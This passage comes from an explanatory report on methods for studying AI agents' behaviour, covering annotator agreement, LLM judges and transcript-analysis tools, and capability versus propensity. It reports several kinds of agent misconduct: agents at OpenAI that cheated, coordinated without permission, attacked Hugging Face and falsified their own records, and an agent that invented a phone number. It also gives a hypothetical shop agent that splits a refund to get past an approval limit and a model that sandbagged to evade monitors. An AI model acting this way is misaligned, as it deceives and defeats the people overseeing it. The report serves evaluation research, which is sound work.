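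Published kappa values vary widely. In *Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of 1,794 runs by coding agents, kappa ranged from 0.78 to 0.94 across the main labels. However, both human annotators started from the same draft by Claude Opus 4.6, which can push annotators towards the same answer. According to *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (2026), Cemri and colleagues analysed 150 transcripts, listed 14 ways in which teams of agents fail, and reached a kappa of 0.88. For *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), four expert annotators judged whether cooperating agents had properly grounded the information they shared. They reached only 0.398 on Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two annotators.

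High agreement can also take several rounds. The three experts in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) labelled 50 of 800 transcripts of agents doing research, and their agreement was 0.85 in the last of five rounds. They agreed more easily on concrete faults, such as code that contradicted the final report, than on the quality of an agent's thinking. Repeated rounds can make a codebook clearer, but they can also teach coders one another's habits, so a newcomer who has only the written definitions would be a better test of the codebook.

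Even perfect agreement between coders doesn't show that a category is right. Lu and colleagues compared categories built from online shopping runs with an earlier list that experts had made. The experts' list used a single label, "inefficient plan", for several kinds of inefficiency. One was rapid switching between paging through results and restarting the search, without learning anything from either. Two coders could agree on "inefficient plan" every time without noticing that it combines problems with different remedies. Similarly, if the shop's codebook didn't exclude offers that the policy requires, both coders would count agents that followed the policy as overgenerous. The team has to test the category against something outside the coding, for instance by checking whether the behaviour changes when ratings are switched off.

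### Open-world evaluations

Close reading takes so long that it suits a study of a few long runs better than one of thousands of short ones. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, argue that AI research needs more studies of this kind. They arrange methods of evaluation on a scale with five levels:

1. Single questions with single answers.
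2. Open-ended chat.
3. Agent benchmarks that record only the outcome.
4. Agent benchmarks whose logs researchers also analyse.
5. Open-world evaluations, in which an agent attempts one or a few long, messy tasks, usually in a real setting, and researchers read what it did.

The term "open-world" is loosely defined, so a sandboxed project can qualify if it is long enough and researchers assess it qualitatively. People may step in at the top level when an agent meets an obstacle unrelated to the ability under study.

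They argue that benchmarks can both overstate and understate what an agent can do. Developers can train on any task precise enough to grade automatically, so a high score may not carry over to other tasks. A capable agent may also score low because of a CAPTCHA or a missing tool. One well-documented success is enough to show that agents can do something, but not how often they would succeed.

For their first trial, Kapoor and colleagues asked an agent to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. They used Claude Opus 4.6 in a scaffold called OpenClaw, on a virtual Mac with its own email, GitHub and developer accounts. The agent took about 45 minutes to write a breathing-exercise app, publish a privacy policy, fill in the forms and submit everything. Apple approved the app ten days later. People intervened five times, four of them because of Apple's rules or a software crash.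 The fifth intervention was avoidable, because the agent had lost track of credentials it had been given.

A record of the outcome alone would have been "published, with one avoidable intervention". The logs also showed that the agent made up a phone number for Apple's form instead of asking for one, although it had asked for help with the credentials. Partway through the wait for the review, without any prompting, it began handing its status checks to subagents and keeping shorter daily memory files, which cut the running cost from $35 to $3 an hour. Waiting still accounted for about $975 of the roughly $1,000 total.

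Neither behaviour is an established strategy yet. Inventing a number helped the agent complete the form, but it did this only once. The researchers had also told the agent that avoidable requests for help would count against it, which may have encouraged it to invent an answer. The change in checking lasted longer and had an obvious benefit, but it also appeared in only one run. The team could give several copies of the agent the same form, with and without the warning about help, and see how many make up a number.

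Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that such trials can't rank models, because two runs of one agent may differ more than runs of two different agents. Readers may also overlook things in transcripts that can reach hundreds of millions of tokens. Longitudinal comparison is harder still because the internet changes and agents may find accounts of earlier trials online, so a trial repeated a year later isn't the same test. Open-world evaluations are therefore better for finding out what to measure than for measuring change, as are the observations of deployed agents described in a later section.

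### The case against human reading

Cherep and colleagues accept that people can get useful descriptions from an agent's actions, but they call the process "slow, subjective, and hard to scale". They also think that inspecting a small sample is unreliable and prone to confirmation bias. Someone who suspects an agent is manipulative will find transcripts that look manipulative. They prefer structured tests and automated methods that compare agents systematically.

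The complaint that close reading is slow is fair. The 900 transcripts in *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* typically ran to tens of thousands of tokens each. If each were 20,000 tokens long, one person reading at an ordinary pace would need about 900 hours to read them all, and the shop's eight agents may write as much in a few weeks.

Kirgis and colleagues reply that evaluators can't foresee every shortcut an agent will find, however well they design their tests. Their example is a benchmark in which agents handle airline customers. They started with tasks that nearly every agent failed and tasks that more capable agents failed more often, used AI models to examine the logs, and then checked each question by hand. Half of the 50 tasks were flawed, with problems such as unclear instructions or a model answer that broke the airline's own policy. On average, agents solved 40.0% of the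 remaining 25 tasks in all five attempts, compared with 20.8% of the full set. Some of that rise may reflect how they picked suspicious tasks, since removing tasks that agents fail will raise almost any score. But they later discovered that another group had found many of the same flaws, which is some evidence that such readings aren't merely subjective.

They also claim that closely reading a few logs yields more information than additional runs would, but they don't measure this. Which is more informative depends on the question. A team needs more runs to tell whether violations have risen from 4% to 6%, but it will learn more from reading if it doesn't know what its agents have started to do.

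The two sides agree in part. A structured test can only target a property that somebody has already thought of, such as how readily an agent gives way to an angry customer. Cherep and colleagues recognise this, and they propose that researchers repeatedly re-examine deployed agents to discover new properties to test. Confirmation bias is a more serious objection to close reading than slowness, because more reading doesn't fix it. Hiding dates, sampling at random, searching for counterexamples and using a second coder all reduce it, and none takes much more time than the reading itself. AI models can also do part of the reading. Lu and colleagues' automated method recovered between 73% and 91% of the categories in human-made lists.

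Once the shop's reader has found the unrequested refunds, the team can write new probes for them, such as a customer with a trivial complaint who never mentions money. The team can then run these probes on forks from week one onwards, and so measure a behaviour that nobody had thought of when the study began, if it has kept each instance's weekly saved states and the original model is still available.

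## Can AI models read the records for us?

*Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) analyses one research project in which an AI agent and its subagents generated almost 13 million tokens. Reading them all would take one person about four months of full-time work, so researchers give much of the reading to judge models. These models can search far more text than people can, but they miss cases, raise false alarms and sometimes invent findings. Errors that vary are especially harmful in a study of change over time, because a change in the judge can look like a change in the agent.

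### From transcripts to counts

Suppose the shop's team wants a model to read all twelve weeks of transcripts. The team first splits them into parts, such as one for each complaint, because models tend to overlook things in the middle of a long text. The right size depends on the question. Dubois and colleagues point out that a single message is enough to identify a tool that timed out, while an inconsistency may only show up over a whole conversation. They kept transcripts whole when looking for refusals, since an agent that refuses at first may comply later.

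A judge model then labels or summarises each part. Summaries are more useful when nobody knows yet what to look for, because a program can group the similar ones. Anthropic's tool for studying how people use its Claude models works this way, as Tamkin, McCain and colleagues explain in *Clio* (2024). One model summarises each conversation. An embedding model and the standard k-means algorithm then group summaries with similar meanings. Another model reads a sample from each group, writes a title and description, and arranges thousands of groups under broader headings. Analysts can also see how the mix of conversations changes over time. With this tool, Anthropic found a network of automated accounts producing spam for search engines, which it could not have spotted from any single conversation.

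The groups depend on what the summaries describe. If the shop's team asked for the topic of each complaint, it would get groups such as late parcels and broken zips, with the unrequested refunds scattered among them. Asking what the agent did that the customer hadn't requested would group those refunds together, but the team would have to think of that question. Clio also discards small groups to protect users' privacy. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from Clio's output, gives 50 conversations as an example of the minimum size. At that minimum, a strategy that one agent had used 30 times could be missing from the results.

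An unexpected group may suggest a hypothesis, such as that agents give refunds to protect their ratings. The team then defines the behaviour and has a judge look for it in every transcript. Researchers did much the same with the reasoning summaries of agents in the AI Village, a public experiment that a later section describes. Docent, a tool from the research organisation Transluce, supports both stages. Transluce's *Analysis Plans* describes a common arrangement in which a model applies a rubric (written grading instructions) to each transcript separately, and a second step clusters the answers. Users can refine the judge and collect expert labels to compare with the judge's.

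In Inspect Scout, an open-source tool from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and Meridian Labs, each such search is called a scanner. According to AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout*, the ready-made scanners look for refusals, attempts to use unavailable tools, and signs that a model knows it is being tested. Some scanners don't need a judge model, because an ordinary program can find an error message such as "command not found".

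Judges need careful instructions. In early runs by Dubois and colleagues, the judge sometimes continued the task in the transcript instead of grading it. They recommend having the judge explain its reasoning before it decides and cite the lines it relies on, which makes invented evidence easier to spot.

Finally, people check a sample of transcripts by hand. They include flagged transcripts to see how many alarms were false, and unflagged ones to find what the judge missed.

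This kind of reading can change how people interpret a score. 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent* page describes an example from Transluce's work. On Terminal-Bench, a test for agents, GPT-5.1 Codex scored 6.5 percentage points lower than the older GPT-5 Codex. Using Docent, Transluce traced the drop to time-outs, which ended 49% of the newer model's runs and 29% of the older one's. Anyone comparing the two models by score alone would have recorded a loss of ability.

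AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* reports similar complications in 6,390 attempts at hacking tasks by agents built on nine models. One agent refused in 10% of its attempts. Several agents gave up readily on difficult tasks, where about 30% of their messages said, in effect, that the task couldn't be solved with the information provided. Refusing and giving up both lower an agent's success rate without showing that it lacks the skill.

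### How accurate are the tools?

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 synthetic conversations with known topics. It placed 94% of them under the right broad heading, compared with 5% for random guessing. This is good evidence that a model can sort conversations by topic, but weaker evidence that it can recognise a strategy. They estimated that a run costs about $49 per 100,000 conversations, assuming about 1,000 tokens per conversation. An agent's transcript can be thousands of times longer.

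Dubois and colleagues built an AI judge to detect refusals, and it matched human labels in 99.0% of 400 transcripts. However, refusals are fairly easy to recognise, and only one researcher did the labelling. They also name GPT-5 as the judge in one sentence and Claude Sonnet 4 in the next, so it isn't clear which model achieved the score.

Pilditch and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 read each of the main research agent's 580 outputs five times and label the activity, for example as debugging or writing up. All five labels agreed for 81.7% of the outputs. The labels are therefore fairly repeatable, but a model can make the same mistake five times, and only comparison with human labels would show how often it does. The agent under study also ran on Claude Opus 4.7, and models sometimes favour their own output when acting as judges.

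Only two of the 580 outputs received the label "hypothesising". The agent may have formed few hypotheses, or allowing only one label per output may have hidden hypotheses it formed while doing something else. Pilditch and colleagues therefore treat a missing label as weak evidence that the behaviour was absent. Their tool puts the labels on one timeline with recorded events such as compactions, making it easy to see what happened just before a change. A new phase of work began within ten tool calls of four of the eight compactions. Those moments are worth examining, but the timing doesn't show that compaction caused the changes.

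### METR's investigation at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI was running AI agents through a cybersecurity test when the agents cheated, coordinated without permission and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them communicated through an improvised message board. Two investigators from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, then spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the investigators' methods in unusual detail.

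The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' raw chains of thought (the reasoning that a model writes before it acts), and a copy of the board containing over 70,000 messages and files. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. Even if the transcripts averaged only one million, one person reading full-time would need more than thirty years to finish them. The investigators instead used about $400,000 in free API credits from OpenAI, mostly to have OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol read the records.

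The researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol sweep the transcripts twelve times, each time for one kind of behaviour, such as deceiving people or helping other agents. For every context window, the model listed the most relevant entries, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Analysis agents built on the same model then studied the highest-rated entries, along with random ones, and wrote reports. In a sweep for agents that tried to alert a human, the researchers found between three and six that briefly considered doing so, and none that did.

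An early sweep for deception missed that some agents had tampered with their own records. The investigators found examples while following up the sweep's results, and a new sweep aimed at tampering found many more.

#### Reconstructing the times

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, so the investigators couldn't directly tell whether an agent had acted before or after a particular message. But agents often saw the time while they worked, for example when they ran a command that prints the date. A script collected these times, and the investigators estimated the rest by assuming that every entry between two known times took equally long. If entry 100 was at 14:00 and entry 200 at 14:50, they would estimate 14:25 for entry 150.

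The estimation method was tested by hiding known times one at a time and estimating each from the others. In about 139,000 tests, the median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of estimates were within five minutes. These figures overstate the method's accuracy because known times tend to cluster, which makes them easy to estimate. The worst estimate was about nine hours off, and others may also be off by hours where known times are sparse. As a further check, OpenAI supplied exact times for 20 actions, and the estimates were within a few minutes of them. The estimates are precise enough for an hourly chart, but often not for determining which of two agents acted first.

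#### Charting activity by hour

The investigators had to decide what counted as a message before they could chart the messages. The board had 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of files that agents had split into hundreds or thousands of pieces. A chart of entries would have shown one large file as a burst of conversation, so the investigators weighted the fragments of each file to count as one message in total. They then used search patterns to sort the messages into types, such as questions, results and shared information. Questions and requests were very common on the first evening, shared information dominated later, and traffic peaked on 11 July.

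The investigators couldn't use search patterns to tell which project a message belonged to, because many messages made little sense out of context. So they had models pick out the important messages that each agent had written or read, match writers with readers, and sort the messages into 56 categories. The investigators combined these categories into broader groups and charted them by hour, which showed when the agents moved from one project to another. They also made a second chart that gave more weight to messages that had changed what their readers did.

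These charts are less reliable than the ones by message type. They drew on about 110,000 messages, more than the board itself contained, probably in large part because they included messages that agents had tried and failed to post. The model was also so bad at telling two of the broad groups apart that the investigators merged them.

### How complete were the records?

OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To find out what was missing, the investigators randomly sampled messages from the board and tried to trace each one to the agent that wrote it. They could initially trace only three of the 15 sampled messages about the attack. OpenAI repeated the check with about 300 such messages and concluded that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity. Selecting transcripts by known signs of an intrusion tends to leave out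 agents that contributed in other ways.

OpenAI then supplied a larger set, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the board. The investigators took 100 new messages and, for 93 of them, found the exact action that had written the message. Six more probably came from agents in the set, although the action was missing, for instance because a transcript ended too early. METR concluded that agents in the set were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity and that their transcripts recorded a bit over 90% of it. A sample of 100 can't give a much more precise figure, since 93 successes give a 95% interval of about 86% to 97%.

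Other studies can use this check if they have a second record that doesn't depend on the transcripts. The shop's team could pick 100 refunds at random from the payments system and look for each one in its saved transcripts. The check only reveals gaps in the transcripts for activity that the second record covers, and some of the agents at OpenAI had also communicated outside the main board.

A complete record can still be wrong. Agents had falsified entries in at least 96 of the transcripts (about 7%), apparently only in small tests. More generally, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports, based on AISI's tests of new models, that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor agents are weakening, some faster than expected.

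### What the analysis agents got wrong

The investigators report that their own analysis agents made mistakes. One left out a large amount of data while preparing a draft chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another made up differences between two sets of transcripts and reported them as findings.

A less obvious problem was that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious change, with a harmless-sounding description, to a Hugging Face project. The analysis agent's account didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. The investigators then had another analysis agent, running the same model, review the case. It made the bias worse by suggesting that the first account might have made the behaviour sound too worrying, partly because other agents on the board had approved the change.

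GPT-5.6 Sol had also been the model behind about 5% of the agents in the events. The investigators didn't catch it lying in its analysis, but they aren't confident they would have. They also couldn't check everything it wrote, because the analysis agents produced well over a thousand pages and often failed to highlight the most important findings. They didn't have time to read much of the analysis from three of the twelve sweeps.

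The investigators think a reasonable person with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of these errors. They also say that a similar investigation in the time available would have been "completely infeasible" without AI. Both claims are plausible. Three people working without AI for six days could have read only a tiny part of the material, and might have missed more than the analysis agents did. Some findings deserve more trust than others. The investigators tested the reconstructed times and the completeness of the records against known answers, but many of the stories about individual agents rest on summaries that nobody fully checked.

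OpenAI's terms of access add some uncertainty because the company could redact non-public information and limited the report to thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning. However, METR states that, except where the report notes otherwise, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. A commenter on the copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* on the forum LessWrong called the terms extremely restrictive and wanted investigators to have the same access and editorial independence as the US agency that investigates transport accidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR acknowledges that a full investigation, including of whether training caused the behaviour, could take weeks or months.

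### Correcting a count for the judge's errors

Even an accurate judge can badly distort the count of a rare behaviour. Its sensitivity is the share of real cases that it flags, and its specificity is the share of other episodes that it correctly leaves alone. The rate it reports mixes real cases with false alarms:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives a correction that the epidemiologists Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

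true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the shop's judge flags 7% of episodes for unrequested compensation. If it flags 80% of real cases (its sensitivity) and correctly leaves 97% of other episodes unflagged (its specificity), the estimated true rate is (0.07 − 0.03) / (0.80 − 0.03), or 5.2%. In 1,000 episodes, there would be about 52 real cases, of which the judge would catch 42 and miss 10. It would also flag about 28 of the other 948 episodes, so 40% of the flagged episodes would be false alarms.

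The corrected estimate depends heavily on the specificity. It would be 2.7% at a specificity of 95% and 7.6% at 99%. If the team measured the specificity on 200 hand-labelled episodes without the behaviour, that measurement would be uncertain by about 2.4 points in either direction, so they would need many more labels to estimate the rate precisely.

Measuring sensitivity takes even more work when a behaviour is rare. In this example, only about 1% of the unflagged episodes contain a missed case, so a random sample of 100 would contain about one. Dubois and colleagues suggest running a broader scanner to collect likely cases, then labelling those by hand. The team could scan for every refund, voucher or waived fee, then check which ones the customer had asked for.

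Checking every flagged case by hand removes false alarms, but it doesn't find the cases that were never flagged. METR's investigators arrived at the 96 transcripts by following up their sweep for tampering, and they found that the sweep had missed some others. They therefore expect the true share to be somewhat higher than 7%. They didn't measure how many of the real cases the sweep caught, but if it caught 80% of them, the true share would be about 9%.

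### When the judge changes

If the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same throughout a study, its errors can't create a shift in the expected rate, but they do make a real shift look smaller. With the shop's judge, a true rise of 10 percentage points would appear as 7.7 points.

Replacing the judge midway removes this protection. Suppose the team switches in week seven to a newer model with a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 94%. The true rate is still 5.2%, but the observed rate jumps from 7% to 10.6%, which would look like a sudden change in the agents. Rewriting the rubric can have the same effect. Dubois and colleagues widened their definition of indirect refusal to include agents that abandoned a task and called it unsolvable, so counts before and after the change would not be comparable.

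The team should have the new judge label the old records too. If it also finds about 10.6% in weeks one to six, the jump came from the judge. If it finds 6% in those weeks and 10.6% afterwards, the agents' behaviour has probably changed. A random sample of old transcripts may be enough if relabelling all of them costs too much. The team should also keep the original labels, along with the prompts, the model version and the judge's full answers, because even an unchanged judge may label the same transcript differently on a second reading.

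The team can detect a provider's unannounced updates to the judge by having it label the same hand-labelled transcripts every week, much as Li monitored a judge.

Relabelling doesn't help when the same judge becomes less accurate because the records have changed. The agents' sessions may grow longer over twelve weeks, and models may miss more in longer transcripts. If the judge's sensitivity fell from 80% to 60% while the true rate rose from 5% to 7%, the observed rate would barely change, going from 6.9% to 7.0%. To detect this, the team has to hand-label samples from both the early and late weeks and measure the judge's errors separately for each.

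## Is a new behaviour a new capability?

In week nine, one of the shop's agents does something that nobody on the team has seen before. The shop owes a customer $180, and any refund above $100 needs a manager's approval, so the agent pays $90 twice. The team searches the whole record and finds no earlier split payment. It would be natural to report that the agent has learned to get round the limit, but at least five explanations fit:

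- The agent has become able to do it. In week one it couldn't have worked out that two small payments avoid the limit.
- It could always have done it but has become more inclined to, perhaps because of a note in its memory.
- It has met its first opportunity, because the shop had never owed anyone more than $100 before.
- Somebody has prompted it differently, for instance by adding a line that asks it not to bother managers.
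- It now judges its situation differently, and assumes that nobody checks small payments, or that the complaint is only a test.

The absence of earlier splits could also be due to chance. If the agent had a one-in-twenty chance of splitting each large refund from the start, there is a 63% chance that it would split none of the first nine.

The shop needs to know which explanation is right because the remedies differ. If a note or a new prompt caused the behaviour, the shop can delete the note or restore the old prompt. But if the agent had lacked only the opportunity, every other agent will probably split payments too as soon as it gets the chance.

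### Testing an earlier copy

The team can separate these explanations if it has kept each instance's weekly saved states. It gives the $180 complaint to forks of those states and to fresh copies, with simulated payments, and changes one thing at a time:

| Explanation | Test | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| New ability | Strong elicitation on the week-one state | The week-one forks fail however the team asks, and the week-nine forks succeed |
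| New inclination | Delete the notes from week-nine forks, and copy them into a fresh agent | Splitting stops without the notes and starts with them, and week-one forks can do it when asked |
| First opportunity | Give a fresh copy the same complaint, tools and permissions | The fresh copy splits the refund as often as the week-nine forks |
| Changed prompt | Swap the old and new prompts | Splitting follows the prompt, whichever state the fork comes from |
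| Changed judgement of the situation | Change the surroundings, for instance by stating who checks payments | Week-one and week-nine forks differ at first, but behave alike once the facts are plain |

Strong elicitation means trying hard to get a behaviour out of a system. The team might tell the week-one fork to pay the customer today without a manager, give it many attempts, and offer general hints about how the payments tool works. The team shouldn't describe the split payment itself, because success would then show only that the agent can follow instructions.

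A success shows that the agent could already split the refund in week one. A failure is much weaker evidence that it couldn't, because a better prompt might have worked or the agent might have held back. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model could deliberately underperform in tests without detection when researchers pushed it to evade their monitors.

Deleting or transplanting the notes shows whether they affect the behaviour, but not how. The agent might learn a new trick from a note, or the note might only record that a split refund once earned five stars. The memory test therefore needs to be run alongside the elicitation test. Several explanations can also be true at once. For example, fresh copies might split 10% of large refunds, fresh copies with the notes 40%, and fresh copies with both the notes and the new prompt 90%.

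A propensity is a tendency in a given kind of situation, so a higher rate of splitting shows a changed propensity only if the team compares the agents in the same situation. If a fresh copy behaves identically when given the same complaint, it already had the same propensity.

### Did GPT-4 forget its prime numbers?

A 2023 dispute shows how easily people mistake a change in behaviour for a loss of ability. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT at the time. For the first release of their results, they asked the models whether each of 500 numbers was prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June, and press reports such as Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* cited these figures.

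The study's 500 test numbers were all prime. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, therefore tested the models on 500 composite numbers, each the product of two primes, and excluded any with a factor below 30 so that shortcuts wouldn't work. They found that the March version of GPT-4 nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "composite". GPT-3.5 had switched in the opposite direction. A model that calls every number prime scores 100% on primes and 0% on composites without doing any mathematics. When the models did write out their reasoning, they usually listed the possible divisors and then asserted that none worked, without doing any division. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that all four versions were "equally awful" and that the study gave no evidence of lost capability.

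Chen and colleagues later added 500 composites to their test. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, and its average answer shrank from 638 characters to 4. This suggests a real loss, since always giving the same answer would score 50%, but the 84% is poor evidence that the March version could test for primes. They drew the composites evenly from all those between 1,000 and 20,000, about two thirds of which end in an even digit or a 5. Checking only the last digit would therefore score about 84%, the same as the March version. The paper's two worked examples of composites that GPT-4 got right in March, 16450 and 9175, are both of this kind, though this doesn't prove that the model used such a rule.

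The revised paper also reports what happened when the prompt didn't ask for step-by-step reasoning. A second task makes the comparison more useful. A number is "happy" if you reach 1 by repeatedly replacing it with the sum of its squared digits, so 13 is happy because 1 + 9 = 10 and 1 + 0 = 1. The models had to count the happy numbers in a short interval. GPT-4's accuracy was:

| Task and prompt | March | June |
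|---|---|---|
| Primes, direct answer | 59.6% | 51.0% |
| Primes, step by step | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Happy numbers, direct answer | 27.0% | 32.0% |
| Happy numbers, step by step | 83.6% | 35.2% |

With direct answers, the June version was somewhat worse at one task and somewhat better at the other. Performance fell sharply only when the prompt included a request for steps, which the June version mostly didn't follow. Chen and colleagues point to a decline in following instructions as a common factor. To show that the June version had lost an ability, researchers would have had to get it to write out the steps in another way, perhaps by asking for the remainder of each division, and find that it still failed. Evaluators should therefore use strong elicitation on the later system when a behaviour has disappeared, and on the earlier system when a behaviour is new.

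Narayanan and Kapoor expected this pattern because a chatbot acquires its capabilities in pre-training, which is slow and expensive, while providers regularly adjust its behaviour through cheaper fine-tuning. The argument is less reassuring for a long-running agent, whose abilities also depend on its tools and memory. Narayanan and Kapoor also acknowledge that the distinction doesn't help users much. If a business's software depends on step-by-step answers, it breaks whether the model has lost the ability to give them or has only stopped giving them, although a new prompt may fix it in the second case.

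### With and without what the agent has learned

Researchers often claim that agents have gained something by learning from experience. In *Artifact-to-Capability*, Ban, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined such claims with a comparison that the shop's team could copy. They define an artefact as anything an agent writes from experience and reuses, such as a note, a small program or a new version of its own code. They argue that most research relies on three signs of success: artefacts pile up, behaviour changes when the agent loads them, and some score rises.

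They tested three well-known designs on Gomoku, a board game in which the first player to get five stones in a row wins. All three used the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Gomoku suits this purpose because researchers can set up exactly the same position repeatedly, and a program can list the acceptable moves in each one.

In the Reflexion design, the agent writes a short lesson after each game and reads up to seven of them before it moves. Ban and colleagues asked the model for a move in 1,756 recorded positions, with and without lessons. Depending on the set of lessons, the move changed in 60% to 78% of positions. But the model chooses partly at random, so they ran the version without lessons twice, and those two runs differed in 46.7% of positions. Without the second run, they would have attributed many of these random changes to the lessons.

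The share of acceptable moves also rose with every set of lessons, from 8.0% to as much as 10.3%. To see where this came from, they split it into two factors:

P(acceptable) = P(legal) × P(acceptable | legal)

Without lessons, the figures were 49.8% × 16.0% ≈ 8.0%. With the most successful set of lessons, they were 83.5% × 12.3% ≈ 10.3%. The agent put fewer stones on occupied points, but its legal moves were no better chosen, and the second factor fell with all six sets. This fall could be misleading if the newly legal moves came in harder positions, so Ban and colleagues also looked only at positions where the model moved legally both with and without the lessons. In those positions, the model made 12 fewer acceptable moves with one of the two sets they checked and 19 fewer with the other.

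They don't count making fewer illegal moves as a capability, because obeying the rules doesn't bring an agent closer to winning. That is debatable, since the model receives the board as a list of coordinates, and keeping track of which points are free is arguably part of being able to play. Separating rule-following from progress towards winning is useful under either definition, because it shows which of them improved.

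The Voyager design stores its experience as small programs. It learned to build an open four, a row of four stones with both ends free, and did so in all 20 games against a simple opponent, but it lost every game. Each time, it reached a position where one move would have won, but its script first checked whether the opponent could win, blocked that move and looked no further. When the team removed the program that created its attacks, the agent won all 20 games. The lost games followed only four different sequences of moves, so they are not 20 independent results, but the fault is visible in the code. The agent contained working code for spotting its own winning move, which somebody judging its abilities by the lost games alone would have missed.

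The third design, the Darwin Gödel Machine, rewrites its own playing code. From one version to a later one, the score that guided its development rose from 347.0 to 357.8, while its wins fell from 19 to 9 out of 20. The score also rewarded long games, and the later version prolonged its games.

One of Ban and colleagues' results raises a problem for their own measure. The first rewritten version chose acceptable moves in 78.6% of the recorded positions, the highest share of any version, but lost all 20 games against the strongest opponent. The original code chose acceptable moves in 48.7% of positions and won all 20. Good choices in isolated positions evidently don't add up to good play, so whether a system has gained a capability can depend on whether single moves or whole games are assessed. The study covers only one game and one model, so it shows that the three usual signs can all be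 present without the expected gain, but not how often this happens.

A similar result has been reported for mathematics problems. Access to a library of skills raised one model's overall accuracy by 14.2 points, but on the problems where the agent retrieved a skill, accuracy was 39.4 points lower than without it.

The shop's team can make the same comparison by running one set of complaints once through forks with the notes and twice through forks without them.

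### How steady progress can look like a jump

Claims about new capabilities are hardest to judge when the capability seems to appear all at once. In 2022, Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and it appears suddenly once models pass a certain size or amount of computation. Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the suddenness may come from how researchers score performance. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes both positions.

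Suppose a task has ten steps, each of which succeeds independently, and the agent gets credit only if all ten succeed. If p is the chance of success at each step, the chance of completing the task is p¹⁰. Steady improvement in p then looks like this:

| Success at each step | Success on the whole task | Chance of at least one success in 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 9% |
| 60% | 0.6% | 45% |
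| 70% | 2.8% | 94% |
| 80% | 11% | over 99% |
| 95% | 60% | over 99% |

Increasing the reliability of each step from 80% to 95% raises the success rate on the whole task from 11% to 60%. Someone who saw only the final scores might think the agent had suddenly gained an ability, although each step had improved by less than a fifth. As the right-hand column shows, a team that watches 100 attempts will probably see its first success once the agent's steps are between 60% and 70% reliable, even though nothing special happens to the agent at that point.

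Any pass mark can have this effect. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, describes the general case. If a score Z improves smoothly and the pass mark is τ, the result of a benchmark that reports only whether Z > τ can jump from failure to success while Z barely changes.

The ten-step example assumes that each step succeeds or fails independently, which is often untrue of real agents. If all ten steps succeed or fail together, for example because one misunderstanding would ruin them all, success on the whole task rises only from 80% to 95%, with no apparent jump. Agents can also notice and repair mistakes, so they succeed more often than p¹⁰ suggests. Scoring each step separately avoids these problems. For the split refund, the team could check how often earlier forks looked up the limit, tried the full payment, and issued a second refund on an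 order that already had one. If these steps were becoming more common from week three, the behaviour in week nine was less sudden than it seemed.

### Do any real jumps remain?

Changing how performance is scored doesn't smooth every curve. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) compared models by their pre-training loss, a measure of how badly they predict text. On two multiple-choice exams, performance began to improve only once the loss fell below a certain value. The same turning point appeared when the researchers replaced accuracy with the probability a model gave to the right answer, which can change by any amount. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), argues that several tasks, including modular arithmetic and some translation, still show breaks. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language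 Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes that occur together in several continuous measures.

Researchers usually train one model of each size. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) instead trained hundreds of small models. Those of the same size differed only in their random seed, which fixes a model's starting weights and the order of its training data. The models learned addition with numbers of up to 35 digits and were then tested on numbers of 40 digits. At many sizes they split into two clusters, one that did well and one that failed, with few models in between. As size increased, the share of models that succeeded rose gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success when the successful cluster became the larger one.

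The two clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues used a continuous measure of error, so a pass mark hadn't created them. They also found a minimum size below which no model succeeded, but it was well below the size at which most models did. On this account, each model either acquires the skill or doesn't, and the chance of acquiring it changes smoothly with size. A provider that trains a large model only once can't tell whether a sudden gain over the previous model came from size alone or partly from a lucky random seed.

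The evidence from larger models is weaker. The team couldn't afford to train them repeatedly, so it scrambled the final layer of small existing models 80 times and trained them further on a mixture of news and exam questions. When exam questions made up 10% of the mixture, the smaller model's results again split into two clusters. But the models in the low cluster may have known some of the answers. They scored near 0% on questions where guessing would give 25%, because they failed to answer in multiple-choice format.

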